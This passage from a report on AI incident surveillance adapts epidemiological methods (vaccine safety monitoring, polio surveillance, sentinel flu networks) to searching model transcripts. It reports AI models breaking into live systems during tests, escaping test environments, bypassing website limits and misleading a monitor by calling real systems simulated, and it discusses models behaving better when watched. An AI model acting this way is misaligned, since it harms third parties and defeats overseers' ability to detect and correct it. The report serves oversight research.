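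That quick comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2015, Graham and colleagues published an adjusted study of about 134,000 older Medicare patients in *Circulation*. Patients on dabigatran had 28% more major bleeding in the stomach or gut than those on warfarin, but about two thirds less bleeding inside the skull and fewer deaths. The pilot's reassuring result was right for the drug as a whole but wrong, at least for older patients, about bleeding in the stomach and gut. A fast search of AI transcripts could go wrong in the same way if it compared two models whose customers do very different work.

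### Checking the same data every week

The Datalink's analysts do not have to wait years for a finished study. They can compare the running total of cases with the expected total every week, using a test that Kulldorff and colleagues described in 2011. For c observed cases and μ expected cases, where c is larger than μ, the test calculates a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

The ratio compares how probable the observed count is under two assumptions: that the true average equals c, and that it equals μ. Suppose analysts expect 4 cases by a certain week and find 10:

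LLR = 4 − 10 + 10 ln(10/4) = −6 + 9.16 ≈ 3.2

Undoing the logarithm gives about 24, so ten cases are about 24 times as probable if the true average is 10 as they are if it is 4. The analysts compare 3.2 with a threshold they fixed before they started. If they plan to continue until the expected count reaches 10, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, the threshold is about 3.5. Ten cases fall just short, but an eleventh would raise the log ratio to 4.1 and set off the alarm.

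An analyst who looked at the data only once would have raised the alarm at ten cases, since ten or more occur by chance only 0.8% of the time when the average is four. Repeated looks need a stricter threshold because each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate gives a false alarm 19% of the time if analysts repeat it ten times as data accumulate, and 32% of the time if they repeat it fifty times. The Rotarix result would have easily exceeded the stricter threshold, because six cases against an expected 0.72 give a log-likelihood ratio of 7.4.

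A developer could monitor a new version of a model in the same way, counting sessions instead of doses. If the old version deleted users' files without permission twice in every million sessions, the developer would expect four such cases in the new version's first 2 million sessions. The comparison is fair only if people use both versions for similar work. If programmers move to the new version first, these deletions will rise even if the new version is no more likely to make them on the same tasks. The developer also needs to choose the harms in advance or tighten the threshold further, because separate tests for 50 kinds of harm, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce two or three false alarms on average.

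### How polio surveillance checks that somebody looked

A country may report no polio because it has none or because its doctors aren't looking for it. To tell which, WHO's polio programme asks health workers to find every child with sudden limp paralysis, whatever the cause. Conditions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, paralyse a small number of children everywhere, so a working system should find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15, or two in countries at higher risk. Health workers must also collect two adequate stool samples from at least 80% of the paralysed children so that a laboratory can test for the virus.

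A country with 10 million children under 15 should therefore find at least 100 paralysed children who turn out not to have polio. A report of zero polio cases is fairly convincing if the country found 120 such children, but very weak evidence if it found only 15.

A country can meet the standard overall and still miss cases in a region where nobody is looking for them. WHO took Nigeria off its list of countries with endemic polio in 2015, when national surveillance comfortably met the minimum. In August 2016, two children in Borno state, where Boko Haram controlled much of the territory, were found to have been paralysed by wild poliovirus. Genetic analysis showed it had been circulating undetected for about five years. Polio programmes therefore check the rate for each province or district as well as the country.

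### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

Developers have no such standard, but Anthropic's 2026 searches for break-ins to live systems during its hacking tests show why one would be useful. The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later assessment.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The incident that Anthropic found last takes place |
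| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its test transcripts |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies the three organisations |
| 30 July | It tells the public |
| August | Staff find a set of transcripts that the search missed, and in it the January incident |
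| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident and the results of a much wider search |

Anthropic took one day to find incidents that were up to three and a half months old, so nearly all of the delay came before the search began. Until July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

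Sampling works badly for rare events. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A company that reviewed a random 1% of those runs would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. At 10%, the chance would be 47%.

Anthropic found the incidents without help from the organisations. Before publishing, it reached two of the three, and neither had detected the activity, so passive reporting would have missed at least those two. It was still trying to reach the third when it published, and had notified all the affected parties by September. A public software registry's automatic defences had removed a malicious package in less than an hour after one of the models uploaded it, but Anthropic learned of that incident only from its own transcripts.

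The first search missed the January incident because it never covered the relevant transcripts. Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent for the search, partly because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. Polio was missed in Borno for a similar reason: the surveillance system did not reach the children, though it could recognise the disease. Preparing for METR's investigation exposed the gap in Anthropic's search before METR had examined anything.

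The wider search deliberately included records where nobody expected trouble, such as tests unrelated to hacking, training runs and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first stage narrowed these 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. A Claude model then searched those and found nothing new of similar severity.

A model may misjudge the transcripts it searches. Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the first three incidents. In the most serious one, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the live systems as simulated and this misled the monitor. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this incident, but it may miss others if transcripts can mislead the model doing the reading, so searches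 should probably include a pass over the actions alone.

What a search finds also depends on what it looks for. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, describes Anthropic's October report on unintended actions, in which Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. These actions were different from the break-ins the September search looked for. That search also did not reveal the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which was seven weeks old at the time.

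### How a developer could prove that it had looked

The nearest equivalent of non-polio paralysis would be a minor event that shows the same early signs as a serious incident. Anthropic found some in August, when it searched recent internal tests for cases where models had got out of their test environments. Models had used several configuration errors, but none had led to a break-in. A developer that reports hundreds of these minor events but no serious incidents has evidently been searching, whereas a report of neither could mean that the model behaves very well or that the search was very poor.

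A fixed minimum rate would not work for AI as it does for polio. Guillain-Barré syndrome occurs at a fairly steady rate regardless of what the health ministry does, but rates of misbehaviour vary widely between models. Anthropic ran simulated tests that could not be completed without probing or crossing a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. A minimum suited to the first model would make an honest developer of the second look negligent, and it would give developers a reason to prefer models that misbehave a little.

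Planting transcripts, the method suggested earlier for measuring sensitivity, avoids this problem because the result does not depend on how often the model misbehaves. If an outside body plants 50 realistic transcripts of failures in a developer's archive and the developer's search finds 45, the search's sensitivity to those kinds of failure is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. The developer should not know which kinds of failure were planted, or it could tune its search to find them.

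The outside body should also plant test records in every archive, for the same reason that polio programmes check every district. If there had been one in the set that Anthropic first overlooked, the company could have learned in July that its search was incomplete. Along with its incident count, a developer could publish how many transcripts of each kind it holds, what share it searched, how many minor events it found and how many planted records it missed. These figures would help readers judge whether a count of zero meant that there were no incidents or that the search had missed them.

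### Searching customers' transcripts without reading them

The collections Anthropic lists in its September search came from testing and training, where the company could read freely. But customers' transcripts may contain medical notes, legal advice or trade secrets. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying patterns of use without staff reading the conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see only groups with enough different users. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics.

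Clio suits questions about common uses, such as how many people ask for medical advice. Its minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare failures. If a model gave the same dangerous advice in three conversations out of a million, an analyst using Clio would probably never see it. Finding such cases requires searching individual transcripts, which is possible only if someone kept them.

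Many business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Automatic filters can still check each request as it passes, but no one can later search the records for a kind of failure that the filters were not built to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions, each of which looks harmless alone.

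Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts how the two companies first responded. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for businesses using its most capable models, while OpenAI looked for a way to keep its promise of zero retention. Their plans have since become more alike, and both, like Sentinel, leave the data under the customer's control.

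| | FDA Sentinel | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With each partner | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | With the customer, or at OpenAI under keys that only the customer holds |
| Who searches them | The partner, using the FDA's program | Anthropic's automatic systems | OpenAI's automatic systems |
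| Who gets the results | The FDA, mainly as counts | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI receives the category and severity |

The last row matters most for surveillance. Sentinel can combine its partners' counts to detect a risk too small to show up in any one partner's data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. A bank might correctly dismiss one odd flag without knowing that 40 other banks had received the same one. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design better suited to counting, because the company learns the type of activity even though its staff cannot read the content. If OpenAI gave an authority monthly totals of these signals, along with the amount of use, the authority could calculate their rate.

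Neither design fully closes the gap. Anthropic's systems analyse a "rolling window" of traffic, and its earlier rule kept data for 30 days. Staff found the January incident at least six months after it happened, by which time a 30-day archive would no longer have contained it. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until its new system was ready, and planned to introduce that system gradually in the autumn. Customers could keep their own logs for longer and agree to run a search program on them when somebody discovers a new kind of failure, which is close to what Sentinel's partners do, but they would have to be willing to find failures in their own business.

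Customers also need assurance that the search program does only what the developer promises. When OpenAI announced its system in August, the technical details were not yet public. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check the claim that the system finds patterns without any employee reading the content. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes remote attestation as a partial solution. A computer's hardware produces a signed record of exactly which program is running, so a customer can refuse to unlock its data for any program other than the promised one. Tetali lists software updates and incident handling among the unsolved problems. The signed record might also give an authority evidence that a developer's monitor ran on the transcripts the developer claims to have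 searched.

### Who could audit a developer's search

An auditor cannot check a search for rare incidents by reading a random sample of the transcripts it rejected. Anthropic's first stage rejected about 472 million transcripts. If ten of them contained serious incidents, an auditor would have to read roughly 122 million to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It would be better to run a different kind of search over the same archive and see whether it finds incidents the first one missed. The auditor could also compare the number of stored transcripts with computing or billing records, which might reveal that a set of transcripts is missing.

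Auditors can also check a company's monitoring against outside evidence. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German wiki, and that OpenAI then confirmed its models were involved. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs could use the dates of such posts to find the sessions that produced them, then check whether the company's monitors had flagged any. OpenAI responded that AI developers still have no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour.

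METR has the best access to Anthropic of any outside body so far. Its agreement to investigate the four incidents initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred. OpenAI did not allow access to such transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would also have access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, says the team has six members and, like Anthropic, compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike METR, which is there by invitation, bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers.

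The terms for publication have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although the company removed nothing. Under the October agreement, Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

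Developers can still redact much of the evidence in an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of research rather than incidents, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An audit of a transcript search should be easier to publish, because its main results would be counts of the records the developer held, the records it searched, and the planted failures it found.

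Another weakness is the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet. FoodNet avoids this conflict because the staff who audit a laboratory's records work for the health department, and the laboratory can't choose them or cut off their pay.

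## Sentinel surveillance: watching a chosen sample of sites closely

Sentinel surveillance collects data at a few chosen sites where people use the model, so it doesn't depend on the developer keeping logs or letting anyone search them. The authority learns a good deal about those sites but almost nothing directly about the rest.

### How influenza networks collect and weight their data

The 4,000 providers in the American outpatient network count all their visits as well as those for flu-like illness. Most reporting systems lack that total. In mid-November 2025, according to CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-like-Illness Reported by ILINet*, providers saw 56,888 patients with flu-like illness in 2,604,311 visits, or 2.2%. If twice as many providers had reported, both numbers would have roughly doubled and the percentage would have barely changed.

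CDC then calculates the share for each state and weights it by the state's population, so that a small state with many participating clinics does not count for too much. In that November week, weighting raised the national figure only from 2.2% to 2.3%. State figures need a further correction because different providers report each week. Children's clinics normally see more fevers than other practices, so a state's flu level could appear to fall because fewer of them reported. CDC therefore recalculates each state's normal level every week from the providers that reported. Even so, CDC warns that the data may over-represent some groups of people.

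European networks differ in design. *Representativeness, Vaccination Uptake, and COVID-19 Clinical Outcomes 2020-2021* (Leston, Elson and colleagues, 2022) describes the English network run by Oxford University and the Royal College of General Practitioners. France's network, described in *Consultations in general practice related to a tick bite episode*, is much sparser. In Taipei, Chan, Tang and colleagues built a third kind of network, which takes its data directly from clinics' software (*Approaching precision public health by automated syndromic surveillance in communities*, 2021).

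| Network | Size | What the sites provide | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 4,000 providers | Flu-like visits by age group, and all visits | Weekly |
| England (2021) | 1,879 practices with 31% of the population | Patient records without names; swabs and blood samples from some practices | Twice a week or daily |
| France | About 2% of GPs in private practice | Cases of ten conditions | Weekly |
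| Taipei (2018–19) | 58 clinics and 8 hospitals | Counts for 23 groups of illnesses | Daily |

The English network pays some practices for each swab they take. Their patients are a small part of the 17 million people whose records the network covers, but only a swab can show which virus somebody has. Adding practices that send only records would cover more people but provide no more information about the viruses.

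Sentinel networks also fail for practical reasons. Taiwan closed its earlier one in December 2009, partly because its sites did not represent the population well and partly because doctors sent 86% of their reports by fax or telephone. The Taipei replacement requires no extra work from doctors, since a program in the clinic's software counts the diagnoses and uploads the totals. In Scotland, GPs are supposed to consider testing every patient who meets the definition. In practice they test those they have time to recruit, according to *Trends in human parainfluenza virus in Scotland*, and they have the least time during busy weeks in a bad flu season.

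### What sentinel sites have found

In November 2023, an 80-year-old in northern England sought help for a four-day cough. England's sentinel network tested a swab and found influenza A, but the virus matched neither of the usual human subtypes. The laboratory sequenced it and identified a swine virus that nobody had confirmed in a person in England before. *A case of swine influenza A(H1N2)v in England, November 2023* (Cogdale, Kele et al., 2024) reports that the patient had not been near pigs and recovered at home. Without the network, the illness would probably have been taken for a chest infection.

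The network was lucky to catch it. *Epidemiological inference at the threshold of data availability* (Fozard, Thomson and Illingworth, 2024) puts the chance of detecting any one such infection at between 4% and 10%. In one week that month, about 3,100 people in the UK consulted a GP about flu-like illness, and the scheme tested 557 swabs, equal to 18% of that number. Between a quarter and a half of people with such an illness see a doctor. Multiplying that share by 18% gives the estimate, which implies 10 to 25 infections for each one detected. The true chance may be lower, because the English scheme also swabs patients with other respiratory illnesses, so some of the 557 swabs probably came from people outside the 3,100.

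Detection came 18 days after the patient's symptoms began, while the 7-1-7 standard sets a target of seven. If the patient gave the swab after four days of coughing, transport and laboratory work took about two weeks. Officials then asked nearby practices to swab more patients and recruited extra practices, and nobody found another case. Because people were still looking for cases, finding none was evidence that the outbreak had ended. Fozard and colleagues estimate that after 14 days of this extra testing without a new case, the outbreak was 66% to 88% likely to have died out.

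Dutch sentinel GPs found something similar in March 2018, when a toddler's swab contained a new mixture of two seasonal flu viruses (*Case of seasonal reassortant A(H1N2) influenza virus infection, the Netherlands, March 2018*). A later paper, *Human infections with Eurasian avian-like swine influenza virus*, reports cases that were "detected by coincidence", according to its full title. Networks built to follow common viruses can evidently find rare ones if a laboratory examines the samples closely, but no country should depend on them for that.

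Airports are another kind of sentinel site, chosen because travellers from many countries pass through them. In 2023, CDC's programme collected anonymous nasal swabs from volunteers at six American airports. Laboratories tested the swabs in pools of up to ten people and examined individual swabs only if the pool was positive. On 10 August, a traveller returning from Japan gave a swab at Dulles airport near Washington. A week later, sequencing found BA.2.86, a heavily mutated COVID-19 variant (*Early Identification of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.86 Variant*).

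Israel reported the variant on 13 August, before the airport's sequence came back, and the first American case, from a health facility, became public on the same day as the airport's result (*Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.2.86*). But that patient was tested on 3 August, so the ordinary route through a health facility took two weeks, compared with one week for the airport.

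Aircraft wastewater can be tested without recruiting volunteers. San Francisco's airport was the first in the United States to test it with CDC, according to Dark Daily (2026). In Berlin, researchers analysed 26 samples from aircraft and the airport and found mutations missing from some of the clinical data of the time, although laboratories had sequenced more than 50,000 patients' samples (*Swift Realisation of Wastewater-Based SARS-CoV-2 Surveillance for Aircraft and Airports*). But a sample represents only the people who contributed to it. One Stockholm treatment plant serves 33% of the population, yet *Wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 from aircraft to citywide monitoring* concludes that virus levels there cannot be generalised to the whole city.

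### Where to put the sites

Health agencies usually start with sites that are willing to take part. Burkina Faso chose its first six influenza sites based on location, patient numbers, accessibility, staff interest in taking part, and whether they had a refrigerator to store specimens (*Sentinel surveillance of influenza in Burkina Faso*). An AI site would need a place to store transcripts rather than specimens.

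In *How many suffice?*, Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013) tested whether a computer could choose flu surveillance sites better than relying on volunteers. Iowa had 19 volunteer sites in 2007. Their best method repeatedly added the site that would bring the most additional people within a 30-minute drive of a site. They then simulated eight flu seasons from two million insurance records to estimate how many cases each network would have recorded.

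| Network of 19 sites | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|
| Existing volunteers | 24.2% |
| Best computer-chosen network | 28.5% |
| Random choice, average of 50 networks | 13.7% |

Iowa's volunteers had done quite well, and the computer could match them with 17 sites. Far fewer would do if the state only wanted to know when the season started, peaked and ended. Two well-placed sites followed the rise and fall of the epidemic with a correlation of 0.9. (The paper is inconsistent about how many are needed to equal the existing network's 0.98, giving six in one place and eleven in another.)

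Choosing sites for the new information each one adds can work better than choosing them to cover the most people. In *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012) designed networks for Texas by adding one simulated practice at a time, always taking the one that most improved a prediction of flu-like hospital admissions across the state. Only two of the first ten were in a major population centre. Flu rises and falls together in San Antonio, Austin and Dallas, so once a network has a practice in one of these cities, a practice in another adds little. The resulting networks predicted admissions better than those designed for coverage, and for most sizes they still did when the researchers designed them on data up to 2007 and tested them on 2008. By the same logic, a second bank that uses the same AI product for the same work would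 add less than a school or a court.

A network tuned to predict the state total can still miss a small group of people. *Balancing Human Mobility and Health Care Coverage in Sentinel Surveillance* proposes replacing 108 of Brazil's 199 sentinel municipalities with others, to cover all 34 Indigenous health districts while still following the main travel routes.

Another idea is to watch the people who are likely to fall ill first. Well-connected people catch infections early, but mapping everyone's friendships is impractical. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, avoided this by choosing Harvard students at random and asking them to name friends. Popular people get named more often, so the friends have more connections on average:

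average for friends = μ + σ² ÷ μ

Here μ is the average number of connections per person in the whole population and σ² is the variance of that number. If students have 10 friends on average with a standard deviation of 5, the friends they name have 12.5 on average.

Christakis and Fowler followed 319 random students and 425 of their friends through the flu outbreak of autumn 2009. The epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends according to diagnoses from the university's health service, but only 3.2 days earlier according to the students' own reports of symptoms. The 13.9-day figure rests on about 60 diagnoses. The researchers also report that the lead became statistically significant on day 16, 46 days before the peak, but they repeated the test daily without the stricter threshold that repeated testing requires. A later study of three networks, *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social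 Networks*, found that the best people to watch depend on the network, the disease and the purpose, and that watching the most connected people can give misleading results.

Most AI failures do not spread from user to user, so well-connected users would not encounter them earlier than others. The closest equivalent to a well-connected sentinel is an organisation that installs each new version on the day of its release. Self-spreading software is an exception, and heavily connected machines would be useful sentinels for it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it moves between devices.

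### How many sites are enough

*Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulated outbreaks starting in more than 3,200 places around the world. On average, detection took only about 20% longer with 20 airports testing wastewater than with every international airport taking part, and doubling the number to 40 shortened that time by less than 10%. The network needed 14 days to detect an outbreak that began in Geneva, but 67 days for one that began in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where few people fly abroad.

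The researchers also estimated that such a network would have detected the Alpha variant of COVID-19 around 29 October 2020, more than six weeks before the British government reported it. This probably overstates the benefit, because British laboratories had already sequenced Alpha from samples taken in September but did not realise until December that it was spreading unusually fast.

Twenty airports are enough because epidemics grow exponentially. Halving the chance of detecting each infected traveller delays detection only by the time it takes their number to double, which was about 3.4 days in the main simulation. A flaw in an AI model, by contrast, is present from the day of release and causes failures at a roughly steady rate per session, so halving the number of sessions examined doubles the time to detection. A sentinel network for AI models therefore cannot be as sparse as the airport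 study suggests.

The number of sessions it needs follows from a standard formula. If a failure occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance that n random sessions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a probability C of seeing at least one, the network needs:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000

Twenty sites that each supply 1,500 sessions a day would reach this number in 10 days. A failure ten times rarer would take 100 days. The formula applies only if the monitor recognises every failure. If it recognises 90% of them, detecting the first case takes 11 days instead of 10.

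Finding a failure takes far less data than measuring its rate. The French tick-bite study sought 200 GPs who would each see about three cases a year, since 600 cases give a margin of error of about ±8% (1.96 ÷ √600 = 0.08). At one failure per 100,000 sessions, collecting 600 failures would take 60 million sessions, or about five and a half years at 30,000 a day. A network of this size could detect a new failure early, but not a 10% increase in its rate since the last update.

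### When failures cluster

The ten-day figure also assumes that a failure is equally likely everywhere. If it occurred only in one language, used at 1% of sites, a rate of 1 in 1,000 at those sites would still average 1 in 100,000 overall. A sentinel site that uses the language would probably reveal the failure within two days, but if no sentinel site uses that language, the network will never detect the failure, no matter how many sessions are examined.

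If planners choose equally busy sites at random, these are the chances of detection within ten days:

| Where the failure occurs | 20 sites with 1,500 sessions a day each | 300 sites with 100 sessions a day each |
|---|---|---|
| Equally at all sites | 95% | 95% |
| Only at 1% of sites | 18% | 85% |

Both networks examine 30,000 sessions a day. The smaller one has only an 18% chance of including an affected site, and collecting more sessions from the same 20 sites would not raise that chance. The larger network costs more to recruit and support, but it is much better for AI because real failures are likely to depend on the language, the task or the software connected to the model.

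Planners can improve on random choice by grouping sites by sector and language and sampling from every group. This makes the sample less likely to miss failures concentrated in one sector or language. It could still miss a failure that appears only when a model reads scanned forms, so choosing at random within each group remains worthwhile.

### Illustration: 240 organisations and 6,000 volunteers

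The following network is hypothetical, though health agencies already use most of its parts. It examines the same 30,000 sessions a day, taking 100 from each of 240 organisations and one from each of 6,000 volunteers.

| Site | What it would add | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hospitals and clinics | Errors that could injure patients | Very sensitive records | Illustration, modelled on GP networks |
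| 60 banks and insurers | Mistakes with money or customers' accounts | Fear of regulators and competitors | Illustration |
| 60 software firms | Early use of new versions, and agents with wide access to files | Probably more skilled at catching errors than other customers | Illustration |
| 60 public agencies | Decisions about benefits, permits and taxes | Slow to adopt new versions | Illustration |
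| 6,000 volunteers | Private use, including advice on health and money | Enthusiasts more likely to join | Exists for influenza, and in part for AI |
| Decoy systems | Agents that go where nobody sent them | No denominator | Exists as research |

Volunteer panels have a good record in health. Flutracking, an Australian online survey, grew from 400 participants in 2006 to more than 26,000 a week in 2016 (*Insights From Flutracking*). It asks everyone each week whether they have been ill, so it also counts those who were well and does not depend on who visits a doctor. *Influenzanet*, about a similar project in ten European countries, credits a weekly newsletter with keeping people involved. For AI, Zhao and colleagues collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* (2024) by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share them. Free access attracts particular kinds of user,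 so the organizers of a panel meant to represent the public would have to recruit from randomly chosen addresses. They should also ask volunteers what happened afterwards, since a transcript does not show whether somebody acted on bad advice.

A decoy system is a computer that looks useful or vulnerable but has no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, described one in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). They looked for visitors that answered as fast as a language model and followed hidden instructions that ordinary attack software would ignore. In about three months they recorded about eight million attack attempts and judged that eight might have come from AI agents. Agents have become far more common since. A decoy cannot measure a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents never visited it, so its results should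 not be added to the network's totals.

**The record.** Each organisation would report its total number of sessions every day. For each sampled session, its software would store:

- the date, language, sector and type of task
- the model and version
- what the model could control, such as email, files or payments
- whether the automatic monitor flagged the session, and whether a person confirmed the failure
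- the type and severity of the failure, with a category for anything that fits no other

The last category is important because new problems will not match an existing label. The English laboratory found its swine virus because a sample tested positive for influenza A but matched no expected subtype.

**Choosing sessions.** Software should select sessions at random as they begin, before anyone knows how they will turn out. This avoids the Scottish problem of sampling whatever staff have time for. Organisations could also send in failures from outside the sample, but analysts would have to count those separately, or the measured failure rate would rise whenever staff reported more. With a monitor of 99.9% specificity, an organisation would have to check one false alarm about every ten days. A failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions would appear in its sample only about once every 2.7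 years, so staff would need occasional planted examples to stay alert.

**Weighting.** Suppose that over some months the network finds 4 failures in 200,000 sessions at software firms and 6 in 100,000 at hospitals. The rates are 20 and 60 per million, and pooling the sessions gives 33. If software firms account for 90% of the two sectors' real use and hospitals for 10%, the correct estimate is lower:

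(0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × 60) = 24 per million

CDC weights its data by state population. No census of AI use exists, so developers and cloud hosts would have to supply the number of sessions by sector and language. Without those figures, the network could still publish a rate for each kind of site but not a national rate.

To protect confidentiality, transcripts would stay with the organisation. Software at each site would do the counting and send only totals, as in Taipei. For a confirmed failure, staff would add a short description without names or trade secrets. The authority would publish results by sector only, because reporting a single failure at a named hospital could identify the patient. People should be able to opt out, as patients in England can. If a failure appeared at one hospital, the authority could ask all 60 to examine every session for a fortnight, as English officials increased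 swabbing around the first case.

### Openly released models

The case for sentinel sites is strongest where a developer has published a model's weights. A hospital running such a model on its own servers, for example, has every transcript but may have no developer to send them to. Matias and Zhang discuss open models in a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, which places its duties on frontier developers. They propose that incident reporting cover the whole chain of companies that put these models to use, because the original developer often cannot see what goes wrong. They add that by early 2026 people had downloaded AI agent tools in very large numbers, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

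Sentinel sites for open models also need to record a digital fingerprint of the weights and which original model they came from. Users often retrain these models or remove their safeguards, so the file name doesn't reliably identify what is running. The fingerprint would show whether two sites have identical copies, and knowing the original model would let analysts compare altered versions with it. If failures appeared in only one altered version, the original developer would probably not be at fault.

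For open models, the network's rates would still describe only organisations like its members and could not be weighted to represent all users. Organisations that join a monitoring network are more careful than average, and criminals will not join at all. Decoys might catch some criminal use, but not a fraudster who runs an open model on a laptop to write letters. The total amount of use is also unknown and hard to estimate from download counts, because one download may serve a million sessions or none.

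### If the model notices that it is being watched

A sentinel network would give false reassurance if models behaved better at its sites than elsewhere. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for achieving set results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

Sentinel sites can reduce this risk because people there use the model in their ordinary work. A nurse asks a real question about a real patient, and the session need not differ from one at a hospital outside the network. The monitor would read a copy of the log after the session ended, and no file name, instruction or account name visible to the model would mention the study. Staff and users should know about the monitoring, but the model need not be told. Developers should not know which customers belong to the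 network, since they could give those customers extra attention.

This works well for the organisations but less well for the rest of the network. Volunteers may mention the panel in conversation, and decoys are artificial, so a capable agent may recognise one and leave. The network's existence would also be public, so future models might learn about it from their training data. A model that behaved well only where it suspected monitoring might then behave well at most large companies and badly at small firms that keep no logs. The network would need to include some of those firms, with logging that the model cannot detect.

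The authority could check for such effects by switching the sampling on and off at random and comparing the number of user complaints when it is on and when it is off. Complaints arrive whether or not anyone is sampling, so a consistent difference would mean that the model, or the staff, had noticed the sampling. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against such effects, because a model that assumed it was always under observation would behave the same way in both periods.

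## Syndromic surveillance: raising alarms before an incident is confirmed

A sentinel site reports a failure only after somebody has confirmed it, and confirmation can be slow. The English laboratory that found a swine virus in a patient's swab needed about two weeks. Syndromic surveillance raises an alarm earlier, before anyone knows the cause, but with less certainty.

### From early signs to an alarm

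Analysts first choose signs that appear early and that somebody already records. Health agencies use emergency department visits, helpline calls, medicine sales, absence from school or work, and internet searches. The earliest signs are often the least specific. For example, people buy diarrhoea tablets before they see a doctor, but they also buy them when a shop cuts the price.

The analysts then group the signs into syndromes. For example, the French army in French Guiana wanted early warning of dengue, a mosquito-borne virus. *Value of syndromic surveillance within the Armed Forces for early warning* (Meynard, Chaudet and colleagues, 2008) gives the army's definition of the syndrome: a sudden fever of at least 38°C, no evidence of another infection such as malaria, and at least one of headache, muscle pain, joint pain or pain behind the eyes. An army doctor could record such a case without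 waiting for a dengue test.

Next, the analysts estimate how many cases are normal for the day. In England, out-of-hours doctors receive almost twice as many contacts at weekends, while ordinary surgeries are closed at weekends and busiest around Monday. A program that compared each Saturday with the Friday before would raise a false alarm every week. The English system adjusts for the day of the week, the month and public holidays, as Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) explain in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*.

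The computer flags any count that is too far above normal, and people investigate. In England, staff assess the risk behind each alarm and act on only some.

### A standard alarm rule

CDC developed a simple rule that many health departments use. It compares today's count with a baseline of seven earlier days, leaving out the two most recent, and raises an alarm if:

today's count > baseline mean + 3 × baseline standard deviation

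Suppose a hospital records these daily visits for diarrhoea (the figures are invented):

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
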